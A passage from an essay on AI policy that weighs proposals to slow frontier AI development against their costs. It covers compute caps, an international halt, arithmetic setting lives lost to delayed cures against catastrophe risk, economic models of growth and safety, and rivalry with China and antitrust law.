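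In August the group called the risk cap its best guess at the ideal system, although the cap would take more preparation. By December it preferred limits on research computing for now. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing, that auditors verify the figures, and that no more than 15 percent of the computing go to capabilities research. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the most explosive phase of progress by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

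A percentage cap would also preserve the leading company's advantage, because a challenger could no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its computing power to research. If one company has ten times as much computing power as another, 15 percent of its total is still more than everything the smaller company owns. Exempting small developers would help, but they would then move fastest in the industry relative to their size, with fewer people watching them.

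Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says nobody knows what pacing AI development means in practice, so opponents attack it for things its supporters do not want and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. Leicht considers an outright pause a blunder, because a country may have to resume from a worse position, but expects governments to try some form of pacing soon and wants them to have a workable version ready.

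### Calls for an international halt

Others think a year or two is far too little. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically useful mental work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

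The critics' charge fits this proposal best. The statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to build, and it sets no deadline. A determined minority of scientists could prevent a consensus, and an unconvinced public could keep the ban in place even after the scientists agreed. Supporters would answer that a technology able to end human control over the future should need the consent of both scientists and the public.

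Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted a treaty that would limit large training runs and track the chips they need.

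Lifland differs from Amodei mainly on how long safety research is likely to take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so any purely American slowdown would be too short.

A halt that ends badly could leave the world less safe than a steady pace of development would have. Companies would keep acquiring chips while the agreement lasted, and if it collapsed they could put all of them into research at once. Lifland and colleagues warn that progress could then be very fast, just when trust between the countries had broken down.

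### How many lives a year is worth

The critics' moral objection is that people will die waiting for cures that a slowdown would delay. Part of their case comes from Amodei himself, who believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and whose father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

The comparison between a delayed cancer cure and the risk of extinction extends to every cause of death, counting only people now alive. If *N* is the world's population, *D* is the number of deaths a year that earlier AI would have prevented, and *Δp* is the cut in the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, the delay saves lives on average when

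*Δp* × *N* > *D*.

About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8 billion. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay saves more lives than it loses only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a fifth of them, the threshold is 0.15 points. The same thresholds hold if the cures spread gradually, because a year's delay pushes the whole process back by a year, and the extra deaths in all the later years add up to about one year's worth of the deaths AI would eventually prevent.

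The threshold moves a good deal with what one counts:

| Assumption | Cut needed if AI would prevent every death | Cut needed if AI would prevent a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Every life now in being counts equally | 0.75 points | 0.15 points |
| Years of life count: 20 for each death prevented, 40 for each victim of a catastrophe | 0.38 points | 0.08 points |
| People born in the next 1,000 years also count | 0.04 points | 0.01 points |
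| The delay has only a one-in-four chance of helping | 3 points | 0.6 points |

Counting years of life favours delay because people who die in an ordinary year are older than the average person. This advantage disappears if AI could halt ageing, since old and young people would then stand to lose about the same very long life. Counting future generations favours delay much more strongly. At about 130 million births a year, the next thousand years would add 130 billion people, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Many philosophers doubt that failing to create someone is a loss comparable to a death, and on their view the first row is still the right one.

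The last row matters most in practice. If companies waste the year, or a careless rival takes the lead, the delay doesn't reduce the risk and the deaths it causes bring no benefit. Someone who thinks the delay has a one-in-four chance of working therefore needs it, when it does work, to cut the risk by four times as much as a delay that was certain to work.

The benefit of delay is also limited by the size of the risk. If AI would prevent every death, the first row implies that someone who puts the total risk from AI at half a percent cannot justify a year's delay, even if it removed all of that risk. Someone who accepts the 5 percent median from the survey of AI researchers that Bengio cites would need the delay to remove about a seventh of the risk. Anthropic's training delay would need to reduce the risk by much less. Three days of lost cures would mean at most about 500,000 deaths, so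 a reduction of little more than 0.006 percentage points would be enough.

### Growth, longevity and caution

Economists have built more complete models, and they disagree mostly because they assume different things about what people want and how danger arises.

Charles Jones of Stanford asked in 2024 how much existential risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simplest example, using AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, and society can stop at any time. It should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1 percent chance of losing everything then cancels a 10 percent gain. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55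 times richer but facing a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra income declines somewhat faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

How much risk people should accept is extremely sensitive to how much rich people gain from becoming richer, which nobody can observe at incomes 55 times today's. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives as well as enriching them, because they are then weighing the risk of dying against the chance of living longer. This result supports critics who emphasize cures more than it supports those who emphasize growth.

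In a 2025 paper Jones considered how much to spend on making AI safer. Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts think AI's risk over the next decade is at least that large. At the usual American value of about $10 million for preventing one death, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. Jones concluded that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on the problem could be justified even without counting the benefits to future generations. The case depends on the money reducing the risk, but such spending need not delay AI development.

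*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper by Nick Bostrom, who wrote the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", covers only the effects on people now alive. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it then lengthens the average life as long as the chance of disaster is below about 97 percent (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400).

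This does not mean people should build it today, because they can also build it later. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves faster than people die, which gives a threshold close to the 0.75 points above. Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full use, because that is when there is most to learn. The argument depends heavily on an enormous gain in lifespan, and it leaves out future generations, which are the strongest reason for patience.

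Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that could turn out to be dangerous. In their model, firms in different industries can adopt it, a disaster may reveal that it is harmful, and industries that have already adopted it may be unable to switch back. Society becomes more confident in the technology as time passes without a disaster, so the best path is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a more productive technology calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose. Without intervention, firms adopt too quickly because they do not bear all the harm. The model covers only the use of a technology, so a company could adopt at the recommended pace while still racing to develop more powerful AI systems.

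Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They separate the risk that builds up with time from the risk that comes with each advance. If a stage of technology is dangerous, passing through it quickly means less time in danger. A richer society will also give up more consumption for safety. Faster progress therefore usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. The exception is when danger rises more than in proportion to speed, as it might if developers had no time to understand one model before they trained the next. Supporters of pacing think this is the case today.

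Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo assume that a developer learns privately about a technology's dangers while working on it, and that the regulator doesn't know what the developer may learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes their 2026 result as showing that an adjustable speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. A developer would be free to work up to a hard limit, which the regulator would move as it learned more. The result gives some support to those who prefer simple caps to case-by-case approval, but only if the regulator raises the limit when what it learns is reassuring.

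### Li Gan's model of a slower takeoff

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model in November 2026 around the AI Futures Project's proposals. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capabilities research and safety research.

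The danger in any month, if no catastrophe has happened yet, is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *dF/dt*] × *e*^(−*S*).

*F* is the capability of the best model, and *dF/dt* is how fast it is rising. The first term, *h*, is the danger of having a model that capable in the world. The second is the danger of advancing to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same factor, so adding 0.69 to *S* halves them. Summing the hazard rate λ over the whole period gives *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

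Under the equation, slowing down does not automatically reduce the total danger. If each term is 0.04 a month at full speed and the laboratory takes one month to make a certain advance, the total is 0.08. At half speed the monthly danger falls to 0.06, because only the second term depends on speed, but the same advance takes two months, so the total rises to 0.12. The slower path is safer only if the extra month produces enough safety knowledge to cut that total by more than a third.

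Nobody knows how much a month of research improves safety, a quantity Gan calls the productivity of safety research. In the model, if research achieves nothing, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of computing would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule restricting research to older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

Gan then supposes that a regulator makes two promises. One is to keep the monthly danger below about 5 percent for the industry, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The other is to delay no advance by more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot overtake. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If every chip is used for safety research, and that research is as productive as in Gan's central case, each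 halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the central case, no policy can keep both promises.

One policy that comes close to this limit is for the laboratory to stop improving its models for a year and use all its computing power for safety research. It then follows its original development path, a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it needs only an eighth of the total for capabilities instead of half, and it can use the rest to continue safety research. The policy keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the central case.

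| | Probability of catastrophe | Loss of services to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, central productivity | 75% | None |
| Learn first, 69% of central productivity | 8% | 13% |
| Learn first, central productivity | 2% | 13% |
| Cheaper version, central productivity | 8% | 4.1% |

Customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is only 13 percent because computing power keeps growing, so most of the value in a five-year period comes near the end. No company could easily survive that long without revenue, and a public used to AI would not accept the interruption. In the version with the smaller loss, customers lose their service for seven and a half months and then get about 39 percent of the computing, compared with 45 percent at full speed. A regulator can choose this version only with good evidence that safety research is at least as productive as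 in the central case, so measuring that productivity would greatly reduce the loss from caution.

Gan says the numbers are judgments, not estimates. Both the 75 percent and the central productivity figure come from the AI Futures Project's August post, which offered its figures "for the sake of example". The post supposed that a well-run slowdown would cut the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treated that slowdown as a 12-month pause and worked backwards to the productivity that would produce this reduction, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. The model assumes that delay reduces risk, so it cannot be evidence for that claim. It shows what would follow from the assumption, and how badly a promise could fail if the assumption was too optimistic.

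The 75 percent risk matters less than it first appears. Gan reran the model with risks as low as 5 percent and found the same limits on productivity, since the ceiling shrinks along with the danger. In the second row of the table, learning first removes about 94 percent of the total danger *H*. If it removed the same share of a smaller risk, a year's delay would pass the 0.75-point test whenever the risk at full speed was above roughly 0.8 percent. But if a year of research removed only a tenth of the danger, the risk at full speed would have to exceed about 7.5 percent. Two people who agree on the risk can therefore still disagree about delay if they expect research to remove different shares of it.

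The model's other weak point is its assumption that safety lessons from early AI systems keep protecting much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless, learning first works only if research is more productive than the central case assumes. An immediate pause works best in the central case. But if half the knowledge becomes useless and stronger systems also make safety research three times as productive, it is better to wait about nine months, as Bostrom's preference for a late pause would suggest. However, a late pause cannot undo danger that has already passed the ceiling.

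Gan puts a value on what customers lose but does not convert it into lives, so the paper does not answer the critics' argument about cures. Gan's monthly ceiling also allows a high total risk. If the three companies together stayed exactly at the ceiling of about 5 percent a month for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, so a law meant to keep the total risk low would have to limit risk over the whole period.

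It is also uncertain whether progress is about to become as fast as these models assume. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but find it less clear how much that will speed up gains in AI capabilities. If the effect is small, there will be more time for safety research even without a deliberate slowdown.

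### Rivals who keep going

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates three things that safe development requires: progress on safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Gan's model assumes the third, because every company in it obeys the rule and the rival is represented only by a deadline. Many critics think a slowdown would fail for lack of this ability.

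*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that a cautious company might reason as follows. If its own work has an 80 percent chance of going well and a rival's has only a 60 percent chance, stopping for good while the rival continues would double the risk, from 20 percent to 40 percent.

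A limited delay can still be worthwhile. If a year of safety work would cut the company's own risk from 20 percent to 10 percent, the delay lowers overall risk as long as the chance of being overtaken is below one in three. A company only a month ahead should expect a higher chance than that. This is why Amodei wants the government to slow all American frontier companies together, and why Anthropic's own delay lasted weeks, not a year.

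The same reasoning applies between countries. Critics point out that an American rule would not bind China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the American Enterprise Institute answered the 2025 call for a ban by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a superintelligence plan backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

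Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by four to eight months. They think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American methods and training on the output of American models. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up roughly a tenth of that year, while a slowdown of several years would need an agreement with China. They add that American companies cannot yet protect their models against spies from a major power, so racing ahead might deliver a dangerous system to China sooner. Slowing capabilities while improving security could lengthen the useful lead.

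In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei answers critics on China by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls. Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's answer but is much less impressed by Anthropic's broader strategy of leading the race to set an example. That strategy pulls rivals towards better safety practices but also towards superintelligence, and Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

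China might also slow down for its own sake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. A government that believed superintelligence would probably escape anyone's control would see no advantage in building it first. But both sides would have to believe this, and keep believing it even if they suspected each other of cheating. As a small first step, the two countries now have a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

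Slowing down also affects who holds power. Any president would be tempted to take control of an office that could halt training at every leading company, and the approval bills raise the same danger. A rule against catching up too quickly would also tend to keep the current leaders ahead. But a race can concentrate power too. If AI speeds up AI research, a company with a lead of a few months could become impossible to catch, and its staff might use systems far stronger than any the public has seen. A rule that lets companies use only older models for research would narrow the gap between staff and the public, because customers would get each new model before the company could use it to build the next.

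An agreement among companies also raises a legal problem because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to restrict output together. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed the government's support. He asked for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

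On 18 September 2026, less than a week after the essay appeared, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). An agreement to hold back better products could harm customers, because the companies could keep charging for worse ones. However, publicly supporting regulation is very different from making a secret deal, and the plaintiffs will have to show that the leaders agreed to something.

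The case reverses the usual complaint about vetocracy, because a private lawsuit could obstruct a decision to be careful. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law ordering every frontier company to slow down would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to make a deal with one another.
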